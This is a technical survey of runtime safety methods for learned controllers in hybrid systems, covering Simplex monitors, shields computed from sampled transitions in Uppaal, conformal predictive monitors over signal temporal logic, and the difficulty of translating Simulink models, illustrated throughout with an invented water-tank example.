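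For both replacement and projection, agents learned best when they received a penalty for each unsafe proposal. *Neural Simplex Architecture* found a similar benefit from penalties on a pendulum. Networks trained only on the corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties did so in none. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world, by contrast, penalized agents settled on worse paths. But that experiment measured how good the agent's path was with its shield on, while the pendulum test measured how safe the network was without one.

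### Tests on real machines

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees, and only a handful used physical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such machines. The first is a pendulum that a motor balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. A neural network trained in simulation controls it, with a standard linear controller as the backup. They approximated the recoverable region by an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x is the vector of angles and speeds and P is a fixed matrix. The monitor switches to the backup when the state leaves the ellipsoid and returns control to the network when xᵀPx is below 0.1. In the run they show, the monitor switched after a strong push, and the backup brought the pendulum back.

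The monitor used by Nesti and colleagues tests the current state, not the predicted next one. They say a guarantee would need the prediction, but they left it out because time was short and the ellipsoid appeared much smaller than the true region. To check this, they ran simulations from points on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. The backup recovered from all of them, but they acknowledge that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. The slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor can detect when the network's answer comes too late and switch to the backup.

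In this experiment, the switching logic ran as code generated from Matlab and Simulink, so engineers can already build a monitor with these tools and run it on a real machine. However, the safety argument is based on the pendulum's equations of motion, not on an analysis of a Simulink diagram.

The second machine is a rover that drives through a corridor using a laser scanner. As it approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in its path, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They kept the safety zones at the sides small, because larger ones would have caused constant false alarms in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the network never commands more than 1 m/s. In another test, they doubled the network's commands to imitate a cyber-attack. The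 rover completed the course, and the zones slowed it several times. But the attack removed the 1 m/s limit, which was inside the untrusted network and had justified the small side zones.

A few successful trials can show that the parts work together, that the computer is fast enough and that the model isn't badly wrong. The rover's trials were useful for this because its wheels slipped on the floor and the researchers had to set the speed limits by experiment. A few trials provide much less evidence about rare failures, since it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

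### When the backup itself fails

All these guarantees assume that the sensor, the switch and the backup work when needed. Suppose the tank's valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to close on each demand, independently of the others. Over 100 demands, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Whether the level then drops below 1 m depends on the pump and the town's water use.

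A machine can easily need its backup 100 times. The simulated rover's network would have needed it in 100 of 1,000 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. If the rover's brakes failed as often as the valve, retraining would have cut the probability of at least one brake failure over the 1,000 runs from 9.5 to 0.8 per cent. The Simplex guarantee doesn't reflect this improvement, because the recoverable region is the same before and after retraining.

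Engineers usually handle uncertainty in these methods by setting a bound on the disturbance, such as the limit of 0.1 m/h on the tank's leak. A bound can't represent a probability such as "once in 1,000 demands", so the engineer must either leave a stuck valve out of the model or treat it as a worst case, as with a failed pump. In the worst case here, the valve never closes and the pump never runs, which drains any tank, so no state is recoverable.

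The same problem arises when an engineer adds a second valve in series. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand is one in a million, or about 0.01 per cent over 100 demands. If 5 per cent of the first valve's failures also disable the second, perhaps because they share a power supply, the probability over 100 demands is about 0.5 per cent, some 50 times higher. The monitor and backup in Nesti and colleagues' rover similarly depend on the same laser scanner.

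## Shields for hybrid systems built from sampled transitions

Solving a safety game requires knowing which states can follow which. For many hybrid systems, no algorithm can compute this exactly from the differential equations and jumps. An over-approximation is a sound substitute, but a shield needs one for every part of the state space under every action, which can take days to compute. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations instead. The resulting shield has no proof of safety, but in one example it took 19 minutes to compute, compared with 41 hours for the reachability calculation.

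### From cells to a game

In their models, the agent picks an action at fixed intervals. Between two choices, a stochastic hybrid automaton (SHA) determines what happens. An SHA is a hybrid automaton with random timing or random jumps, so it can describe a tank whose pump fails at random. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the continuous states into a grid of equal cells.
2. Choose n evenly spaced points per dimension in each cell. With k dimensions, that makes nᵏ points.
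3. From each point, simulate every action for one control period. If any simulation that starts in cell C under action a ends in cell C′, record a transition from C to C′.
4. Discard every cell that contains an unsafe state and solve the game on the rest, with the same backward computation as for finite models.
5. During operation, look up the cell that contains the current state and allow only the actions that lead from it to safe cells.

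If step 3 found every possible transition, the shield would be provably safe at the moments when the agent acts. Like a shield from a finite game, it could still miss a violation between two decisions. For the tank, an engineer could prevent this by adding a mode that the system enters when the level drops below 1 m and never leaves.

A single simulation shows only one outcome of a random event. Brorholt and colleagues therefore treat a random variable as an extra dimension and try evenly spaced values across its range. If they know which value is worst, they can try only that one. For example, if a ball loses between 3 and 15 per cent of its speed at each bounce, they can assume it always loses 15 per cent.

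In both cases the game records whether an outcome is possible but not how likely it is, so the shield is again worst-case.

### Two kinds of error on the tank

Suppose the grid for the invented town tank has cells 1 m high, the pump has failed, and the town draws the maximum, s = 1.5. A water level in the cell between 2 and 3 m then falls to between 0.5 and 1.5 m.

A level of 2.5 m is safe under this action, because it falls to exactly 1 m. But 2.4 m falls to 0.9 m, and the shield treats all levels in a cell alike, so it forbids the action throughout the cell. At 2.5 m, the shield allows 9 of the 15 pairs of inflow and cap, whereas the exact calculation allowed 12. With cells half a metre high, the shield would also allow the other three. In a model with four dimensions, though, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 16.

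Samples can cause the opposite error and make a shield too permissive. If the computer simulates only from 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9 m, the level ends at 1, 1.2 and 1.4 m. All three lie in the cell from 1 to 2 m, which is safe because the agent can set the cap to zero there. The shield would approve s = 1.5 for the whole starting cell, and a level of 2.2 m could then fall to 0.7 m. A sound over-approximation can make a shield too strict, but not too permissive.

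A sample on the lower edge of the cell would have shown the danger, since the lowest starting level gives the lowest outcome. If the worst outcome always comes from a corner of the cell, a few samples at the corners are enough. The worst outcome may come from a point between the samples if the system has jumps or strongly curved dynamics.

Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, compute control policies for systems with unknown equations. To make sampling sound, they assume a known bound on the noise and a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that two outcomes can be at most L times as far apart as their starting states. For the tank with a failed pump and full demand, L = 1. One simulation from 2.5 m ends at 1 m, and every other level in the cell is within 0.5 m of that starting level, so the level might end as low as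 0.5 m. The method would reject the action even without a sample from the lower half of the cell. If the engineer counts pump failures as noise, the noise bound has to include the loss of the whole inflow, and the result then covers failures even if no sample contained one.

Many hybrid systems have no such constant. A ball that hits the ground just before the control period ends is moving up at the end, while one that started slightly higher is still moving down. Two starting states can be arbitrarily close and still lead to very different velocities, so no finite L works.

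### How the sampled shields performed

Brorholt and colleagues tested their method on five models. In one, a player must keep a ball bouncing while hitting it as rarely as possible. In another, a walker must cover a distance within a time limit by choosing between slow steps and fast ones that carry a larger penalty. In the cruise-control model, a car follows another as closely as it can without crashing.

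The other two come from industry. A DC-DC converter raises 10 volts to 15 and must keep the output within half a volt of 15 while switching as little as possible. An oil pump must keep the volume in a storage vessel between two limits while consumption follows a 20-second pattern with random deviations. After the pump switches off, it must stay off for two seconds.

To check a finished shield, they ran it for a million episodes with an agent that picked at random among the allowed actions. They used a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and would then rarely test the shield. The table shows some of the results.

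| Model | Cells | Points per dimension | Computing time | Violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | found |
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | none |
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | 4 | 19 min | none |
| Cruise control | 1.5 million | 4 | 36 min | none |
| DC-DC converter | 7 million | 4 | 1 h 19 min | none |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | none |

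For comparison, they computed the ball's transitions with JuliaReach, a reachability tool that produces over-approximations. On the grid of 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours and produced a shield that largely agreed with the sampled one but was slightly stricter. Doubling the time step reduced the computation to 24.5 hours, but the result was so cautious that it classed the starting state as unsafe. On the coarser grid, the computation with JuliaReach produced no shield.

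The two kinds of error can offset each other, as they did for the converter. On a grid of 310,000 cells, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed the million-run test. Sampling three or four points found transitions that the sparser sampling had missed, and on such a coarse grid these were enough to make the starting state unsafe, leaving no usable shield. The shield that passed the test existed only because its sampling was incomplete.

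If a million runs produce no violation, we can be 99 per cent confident that the probability of a violation is at most about 5 in a million per run. For the ball, the paper reports 1 in a million, a bound that would need several million runs. This figure applies to the random agent. A trained agent visits different states, and if the reward is highest near the edge of the safe region, it will spend much of its time where a missing transition does the most harm. An operator should therefore repeat the test with the agent that will run the machine.

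### Shielding before or after training

Brorholt and colleagues also compared agents that trained under a pre-shield with agents that got a post-shield only after training. As a baseline, they trained unshielded agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation. Larger penalties made these agents safer but did not reliably prevent violations.

The pre-shielded agents performed better than the post-shielded ones because they could plan around the shield's restrictions. A post-shield may have to correct a strategy that depends on unsafe actions. In cruise control, a post-shield that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones led to an average cost of 11,371. Choosing the replacements to minimize cost reduced this by only 5 per cent, to 10,768, and made the shield intervene more often. The pre-shielded agent's cost was 6,912.

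### Grids that fit the motion

The number of cells limits the method more than anything else. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of cells needed by changing the coordinates. Its simplest example is a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance. On a coarse square grid, a cell on the orbit also overlaps orbits slightly closer in, so the point appears able to drift inwards from cell to cell, and every cell ends up looking unsafe. With angle and radius as coordinates, the radius never changes, so the apparent drift disappears.

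For a satellite that must avoid several obstacles, this change cut the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 161 seconds to 10. For the ball, the paper replaces the height p with the mechanical energy 9.81p + v²/2, where v is the velocity. This energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, and 650 cells were enough, compared with 520,000 in the original grid. The paper gives computing times of 1.3 seconds for the new grid and 19 minutes for the original, but the second figure matches the 2023 run on 3.6 million cells, so the real speedup may be smaller.

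They knew of no such constant for a pole balancing on a cart, so they computed a rough shield with a lookahead of only three steps, fitted a cubic curve to its boundary and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

The state space also grows with the number of agents, because each agent adds its own variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) splits the overall safety requirement into one obligation per agent and computes a separate shield for each, which cut computing time from hours to seconds.

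### Uppaal Coshy and rare failures

In 2023, the researchers had to write the sampling code for each model by hand. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automated the method within Uppaal, a family of tools for modelling and analysing systems in which timing matters. The time between decisions also no longer has to be constant. The user states the safety property and the grid in one query. In the water tank example in Uppaal's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, the grid has 120 cells, one for each combination of five modes and 24 intervals for the water level.

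Coshy also merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions and stores the result as a decision tree. Merging reduced the ball's 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions and the converter's 136,800 to 571. The smaller size matters for the small computers inside machines. Brorholt and colleagues found no violations in 10,000 test runs per model, so the probability of a violation is at most 0.053 per cent per run, at 99 per cent confidence.

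Automating the method changed how it handles randomness. Detecting every source of randomness in a Uppaal model proved difficult, so Coshy lets the simulator draw random values and repeats each simulation m times. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can miss unusual cases. They used m = 20 for the two models with the most randomness.

For rare failures, 20 repetitions are far too few. Suppose the tank's pump fails in 1 per cent of hours, the town draws its full cap, and Coshy tests inflow 2 with cap 1.5 from 2 m, 2.5 m and just under 3 m. The danger shows up only if the pump fails in a simulation from 2 m. The probability that 20 repetitions contain no such failure is 0.99²⁰, about 82 per cent. It would take 459 repetitions to find the danger with 99 per cent probability, and about 46,000 if the pump failed once in 10,000 hours. If the 2023 method included the pump's state as an extra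 dimension, it would simulate a failure every time.

An engineer can set the failure probability to 50 per cent while computing the shield, so that 20 repetitions miss a failure only about once in a million times. This works because the game ignores how likely an outcome is. The agent's training and the final test should then use the true failure rate.

### What Uppaal Stratego can express

Coshy works with Uppaal Stratego, an older tool in the same family that combines exact games with learning. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) describes how Stratego starts from a stochastic model and turns every random event with positive probability into a move by an opponent. Stratego then solves the resulting timed game, in which clocks measure how long each mode has lasted. The solution serves as a pre-shield while an agent learns to minimize the expected cost in the original stochastic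 model. Finally, Stratego estimates the outcome from random simulations, a technique called statistical model checking.

In their 2024 thesis plan, Blohm and colleagues discuss Stratego separately from shielding and object that its underlying formalisms are less expressive than SHA, particularly for continuous behavior governed by differential equations. The objection holds for the exact games, where a clock can measure how long a pump has been out but not how fast a tank drains when the outflow depends on the water level. According to Brorholt, Uppaal's language accepts differential equations and learning still works with them, but they make the exact game undecidable. A shield built from sampled transitions can be used for such models.

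The objection therefore doesn't apply to Stratego's modelling language, or to learning and simulation. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, used Stratego to model a Danish fjord that 14 gates separate from the North Sea. The model consists of five SHA, and the water level h follows

h′ = (K · A · √|h_sea − h| + Q) / F,

where A is the open area of the gates, Q the inflow from streams and F the surface area of the fjord. K is a constant whose sign and size depend on the direction of flow. Stratego solves this equation numerically.

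The level must stay between 0 and 0.25 m above a reference height. Kristjansen and colleagues use a learned controller without a shield, and train a new one whenever a new weather forecast arrives. In simulations of normal, high and low sea levels, the learned controllers met the safety requirements and a baseline controller did not. These results apply to the simulated scenarios and provide no worst-case guarantee.

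The Aalborg work answers the claim if the claim is read as being about hybrid systems, and the first paper appeared a year before the thesis plan. An engineer can describe a pump with random failures as an SHA, compute a shield, train an agent under it and obtain a confidence interval for the probability of a violation. The shield ignores the failure rate, but the training and the final estimate use it. The method's design implies that it can handle random failures, but the case studies for these shields don't demonstrate this. In them, chance affects quantities such as the speed a ball loses or the amount of oil a machine uses, and none of the studies includes a breakdown.

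The method still does not read Simulink models, so someone has to write the model in Uppaal's language. An earlier industrial study by Cassez, Jessen and colleagues used Simulink alongside Uppaal, but only for simulation, with separate models for computing and verifying the controller. Sampling might suit Simulink better than the other methods, since it needs only a simulator that can start from any chosen state. But a Simulink diagram's state includes the stored value of every integrator and delay block, and each value that affects safety would add a dimension to the grid.

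## Monitors that predict violations from data

A shield built from sampled transitions needs a simulator that can start from any state. Many engineers have only recordings of complete runs, from a simulator or from the machine. These recordings are enough to build a monitor that predicts whether the current run will violate a requirement, with a limit on how often the prediction is too optimistic.

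### Writing the requirement as a formula

Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic for quantities that vary continuously, which became known as signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements are comparisons such as h ≥ 1. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them, and temporal operators add time limits. G[a,b] φ means that φ always holds between times a and b from now, and F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment in that interval. A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. With time in hours, the requirement that the invented town tank stays at or above 1 m for the next three hours is

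G[0,3] (h ≥ 1).

Formulas can be nested. For example, G[0,24] (h < 1.5 → F[0,2] (h ≥ 2)) means that whenever the level is below 1.5 m in the next 24 hours, it returns to at least 2 m within two hours.

Maler and Nickovic wrote a program that turns such a formula into a monitor, which checks whether a recorded signal satisfies it. The check covers only the recorded run. They tried their prototype on simulation traces from Matlab and Simulink, so monitors could already check Simulink runs 20 years before the thesis plan.

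Later researchers added a robustness score ρ, which measures by how much a formula holds or fails:

- The score of h ≥ 1 is h − 1.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest score in its interval, and F takes the largest.

If the tank's level falls from 2.5 m to 1.3 m and then recovers, G[0,3] (h ≥ 1) has a score of 0.3, meaning the formula would still have held if the level had been 0.3 m lower throughout. The formula holds if the score is positive and fails if it is negative.

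### From checking to forecasting

At nine o'clock, a monitor can't yet evaluate a formula that requires the level to stay at or above 1 m until noon. An ordinary monitor gives no verdict until noon arrives or the level drops below 1 m, so any warning of a violation comes too late. A predictive monitor forecasts the level for the remaining hours and computes the robustness of the forecast. If the lowest forecast level is 1.4 m, the robustness is 0.4.

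*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal prediction to find out how far such a forecast can be trusted. This statistical method turns past errors into a bound on the next one.

1. Record runs of the system. Train a predictor on some of them and set the others aside as calibration runs.
2. Stop each calibration run at the time when the monitor will make its forecast, predict the rest, and compute the error R = forecast robustness − actual robustness. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
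3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest. Let C be the error with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted probability of exceeding the bound.
4. During operation, clear the run if its forecast robustness is above C, and give a warning otherwise.

With 199 calibration runs and 95 per cent coverage, C is the 190th smallest error, because (199 + 1) · 0.95 = 190. If C is 0.25 m, the monitor clears a run with a forecast robustness of 0.4 m and warns at 0.2 m.

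The theorem assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are independent draws from the same distribution. Then

P(actual robustness ≥ forecast robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof is that the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 190 with probability 190/200. This doesn't require equations of motion, an assumption about the shape of the distribution, or even a good predictor, although a poor predictor makes C so large that the monitor gives a warning nearly every time.

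*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), states that the method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ calibration runs. That is 19 runs for 95 per cent coverage and 999 for 99.9 per cent.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

The 2022 paper tests the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that must avoid hitting the ground. The monitor uses only past altitudes to forecast whether the altitude will stay above a limit for the next two seconds. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,520 runs and calibrated the monitor on 5,680. The error stayed within the bound in 96 of 100 test runs, and none of the runs the monitor cleared went below the limit.

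In the second test, two learned controllers kept a simulated car in its lane. The simulator runs in real time, so the researchers had only 200 calibration runs per controller. For each controller, the error stayed within the bound in 95 of 100 test runs. The monitor wrongly cleared one run of the first controller and none of the second. The researchers reused the same predictor for a second requirement, that the car return towards the middle of the lane soon after a large deviation, and had to repeat only the calibration.

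A second version of the method bounds the forecast error at every future step and then computes the worst robustness within those bounds. This shows the engineer which part of a formula is at risk, but it must divide the permitted error probability among the steps, which requires more calibration runs. The F-16's 200 steps need at least 3,999, far more than the researchers had for the car.

Each guarantee covers a forecast made at one fixed time. A monitor that forecasts every minute for three hours makes 180 forecasts, and the probability that at least one has an error above its bound can be much higher than 5 per cent. An engineer can avoid this by using the largest of the 180 errors in each calibration run as that run's score.

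These monitors work on hybrid systems with random behavior and bound a probability. The F-16's controller, for example, combines a finite automaton with differential equations. An engineer could calibrate such a monitor on Simulink runs as easily as on other runs, but none of the conformal studies described here reports doing so. The randomness in the two tests comes from starting conditions and control noise, not from failures.

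### Rare failures and average coverage

The 95 per cent is an average over new runs and over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have drawn. The true coverage varies from one set of 199 runs to another, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that a particular set gives at least 95 per cent coverage can use the 195th smallest error instead of the 190th.

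Rare failures are a bigger problem. Suppose the tank's pump breaks down in one run in 1,000. The probability that 199 calibration runs contain no breakdown is 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 82 per cent. Even if one run contains a breakdown, it will probably make no difference to C, because that run's error is likely to be among the nine largest, which lie above C.

The monitor could therefore clear every run that ends in a breakdown without contradicting the theorem, since those runs make up only 0.1 per cent of the total. The theorem limits the probability that a run is cleared and then violates the requirement, but not the share of violations that the monitor misses.

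Higher coverage needs more runs and can make the monitor useless. Coverage of 99.99 per cent needs at least 9,999 runs, and about ten of them would contain a breakdown. With exactly 9,999 runs, C is the largest error among them. If breakdowns happen without any earlier sign, C will be about as large as the drop that a breakdown causes. The monitor will then warn whenever a breakdown could cause a violation, which makes it nearly as pessimistic as a worst-case shield.

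Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, calibrate their monitor only on runs that end in a violation, which does limit the share of missed warnings. In their example, a pilot tests an aircraft whose exact properties are unknown, and the monitor must warn a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They built ten data sets, each by simulating aircraft with random properties until they had 50 failing runs, and tested each resulting monitor on 500 runs. The average share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 failing runs, that limit can't be lower than 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The method doesn't limit false alarms, although there were few in the tests.

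If one tank run in 1,000 fails, collecting 50 failing runs takes about 50,000 simulations. An engineer can avoid most of them by forcing the pump to break down in every simulation, as long as the timing and circumstances match those of real breakdowns. The aircraft's early behavior reveals the danger because its properties stay the same throughout a flight, but a pump may stop without warning, and the monitor can then react only to the falling level. If the pump stops at 1.1 m and the town draws 2 m/h, the level reaches 1 m in three minutes.

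### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, and real machines behave differently. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep the guarantee if the difference is limited. One of their measures is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the pump breaks down in 1 per cent of simulated runs and 4 per cent of real ones, and nothing else differs, ε is 0.03.

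The monitor then uses the error with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up. With 199 runs and 95 per cent coverage, that is the 196th smallest error instead of the 190th. If ε is 0.05 or more, no number of calibration runs gives a finite bound.

In one example, Zhao and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the random variation in an F-16's altitude from 3 feet to 3.5, and set ε = 0.142 to cover the change. They used 2,000 calibration runs and repeated the experiment 50 times. Only the corrected method reached the target of 80 per cent coverage. The researchers acknowledge that engineers often don't know ε exactly and have to choose a value.

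Weighted conformal prediction assumes that only the conditions change, for instance because a town has more hot days, and gives more weight to calibration runs from conditions similar to the new ones. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to learn STL formulas from data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) combines a generative model with a correction for the difference between its data and the real environment.

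Adaptive conformal prediction assumes nothing about the distribution. It updates δ after every outcome:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss makes the next bound more cautious. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes the adjustment larger after costly misses. The basic adaptive method guarantees only the long-run average of misses. That suits frequent small errors, but if the first miss is a dry tank, the adjustment comes too late.

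### Uncertain measurements

A forecast also depends on the sensor readings it uses. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, Runtime Verification 2026) presents a monitor that tracks how measurement errors spread through its calculations. The monitor distinguishes a constant calibration error from a random error that is new in every reading.

This distinction matters when a monitor calculates how fast the tank is draining. Suppose the gauge has a constant error of up to 0.1 m and a random error of up to 0.02 m, and two readings an hour apart are 2.5 m and 2.1 m. The constant error cancels out, so the level fell by 0.4 m, give or take 0.04 m. A monitor that treats each reading as a separate interval would have to allow for an error of up to 0.24 m.

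Every reading adds a new random error, so an exact monitor needs more and more memory. Finkbeiner and colleagues represent the possible values by a zonotope, the shape used in reachability calculations. When the zonotope has too many generators, they replace it with a simpler, slightly larger one. The monitor raises an alarm when more than a chosen share of the possible values lies beyond a limit. If the chosen share is at most half, the simplified monitor raises every alarm that the exact one would.

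In simulations of a factory robot that must stay within a certain area, the best simplification caused false alarms 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent for plain intervals. All the methods processed each reading in under 100 microseconds. The monitor relies on known error limits. It makes no forecasts and uses no probabilities, so it complements conformal prediction.

### Acting on a warning

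A warning prevents a violation only if a person or a backup controller responds in time. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) connect a predictive monitor to the insulin supply of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose blood sugar must stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

Dong and colleagues use a neural network to forecast the next 30 minutes from the past 30. They run it 30 times, switching off random connections each time, and compute a 95 per cent band from the spread of the forecasts. The monitor then computes the robustness at both edges of the band. If the band runs from 40 to 65 and the lowest allowed value is 70, the robustness lies between −30 and −5.

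The controller responds to the worst case. It stops the steady insulin supply if the forecast falls more than 20 below the lower limit, and cuts it to 80 per cent if the shortfall is smaller. If the forecast exceeds the upper limit, it raises the supply to 120 or 150 per cent. It can also give the insulin for a meal before the patient eats.

The study used 30 virtual patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical tests. Dong and colleagues simulated 85 days per patient to train and test the predictor, and another seven days to test the controller. They compared the monitor with one that checks only the average forecast, and the controller with a standard controller that makes no forecasts. The F1 score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as false alarms or missed violations increase.

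| Patients | Warning time, average forecast | Warning time, band | F1, average forecast | F1, band | Time in range, standard controller | Time in range, adapted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 0.54 | 0.93 | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 0.78 | 0.71 | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 0.88 | 0.90 | 63.6% | 74.8% |

The earlier warnings and the longer time in range were statistically significant in all three groups. The average number of episodes of high or low blood sugar also fell in every group, but the drop was significant only for adults. With ten patients per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect in the others. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the forecasts from that of giving insulin before meals. The 95 per cent band comes from the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, so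 it lacks the coverage guarantee that conformal prediction provides.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses conformal prediction inside a shield for a learned controller that sets an F-16's throttle. The shield forecasts the airspeed for each possible throttle setting and picks one that keeps the worst-case robustness positive, if there is one. Under the hardest test conditions, with a different aerodynamic model, noise and delays, the controller met the speed requirement in 12 of 20 runs without a shield and in 19 with it. With a simpler filter that only limits how quickly the throttle can change, it met the requirement in 15 runs, and the four-run difference between the shield and the filter could be due to chance.

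The theorem doesn't support Beirami and Islam's claim that the result is a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions. They calibrated the shield under normal conditions and chose only 70 per cent coverage for a forecast one step ahead, while the shield forecasts six steps ahead.

A shield computed by solving a game exactly can also use forecasts. *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu Feng, 2025) describes a robot that predicts where pedestrians will walk, uses adaptive conformal prediction to bound the errors in those predictions, and recomputes its winning region as it moves. It was safer than the robots it was compared with, but took longer to cross the most crowded of three test sites.

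Any response makes calibration harder, because it changes the runs that follow. Suppose the engineer calibrates the tank's monitor on runs without interventions. If the monitor cuts the supply at one o'clock, its forecast at two o'clock is for a kind of run missing from the calibration data. Collecting new runs with the response switched on gives a new value of C, which changes when the monitor intervenes and so changes the runs again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of interacting machines by comparing the errors before and after such a change under the same random events.

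## Contracts and monitors derived from Simulink models

An engineer can calibrate a conformal monitor on recorded Simulink runs without knowing how the model's blocks work, but a guarantee for every possible run needs a description of everything the model can do. A shield synthesiser such as Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy takes a finite list of states, actions and possible next states as input, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X takes a hybrid program. A Simulink file contains neither, so someone has to translate it into the form the tool needs.

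### Why a diagram is hard to translate

*Mechanically Proving Determinacy of Hierarchical Block Diagram Translations* (Preoteasa, Dragomir and Tripakis, 2016) describes the meaning of a Simulink model as "what the simulator does". Simulink is closed-source, so anyone writing a translator has to infer each block's behavior from the documentation and test runs.

A translator also has to combine the blocks in some order, and the order might change the result. Preoteasa and colleagues explain this with a diagram that computes a running sum. For the invented town tank, with the level measured once an hour, such a diagram would have three blocks. Add adds the hour's net inflow u to the previous level, Delay stores the result for an hour, and Split sends the stored level both to the output and back to Add. If m is the stored level, the whole diagram computes

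output = m, next m = m + u.

A translator can join Add to Delay first and then close the loop through Split, or it can start with Delay and Split. *Translating Hierarchical Block Diagrams into Composite Predicate Transformers* (Dragomir, Preoteasa and Tripakis, 2015) implemented three strategies and compared the size and readability of the resulting formulas on several models, including one from Toyota. The 2016 paper gives a fully computer-checked proof that all orders lead to equivalent formulas. The researchers knew of no earlier translation of block diagrams with such a proof. The proof shows only that the translations agree with one another; checking that they agree with Simulink requires running the simulator and comparing the results.

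The solver settings matter too. Suppose a valve should close when the level reaches 1 m, and the tank starts at 2.5 m and loses 2 m/h. A solver with fixed 15-minute steps reaches exactly 1 m after 45 minutes and closes the valve in time. With 6-minute steps, the solver computes 1.1 m after 42 minutes and 0.9 m after 48, so the same diagram violates the safety property. In a hybrid program, time is continuous and the valve closes at exactly 1 m. A proof about the program therefore covers an idealized version of the diagram, without the solver's errors.

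Most control diagrams also mix continuous signals, such as the level, with discrete ones, such as the agent's hourly choice, and the translation has to keep track of when each discrete block acts. Many also contain state machines, which engineers draw in Stateflow, a part of Simulink. Stateflow has no official formal semantics either. *Machine-checked executable semantics of Stateflow* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines one for a large subset of the language, proves that it always gives a single result, and checks it against a collection of examples.

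The RL Agent block is a separate problem because it contains a neural network. A complete translation would have to include every weight, and further training would make it out of date. The rest of the diagram also tends to be larger when the controller is learned. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compared two versions of each of eight Simulink systems, including a cruise control, a wind turbine and a rocket lander. The versions with a learned controller had on average 25.7 per cent more core blocks and 20.5 per cent more connections than those with a conventional one.

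### What existing tools leave out

Many Simulink translators avoid continuous dynamics. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reviews several that turn discrete-time diagrams into input for a model checker or an automatic prover. Other translators handle differential equations. Preoteasa and colleagues list translations into hybrid automata, into the process language Hybrid CSP and into the input format of SpaceEx, a reachability tool. Blohm and colleagues argue that the methods for hybrid Simulink models either apply only to a special class of systems or check only worst-case safety, and that they leave out learning and random components.

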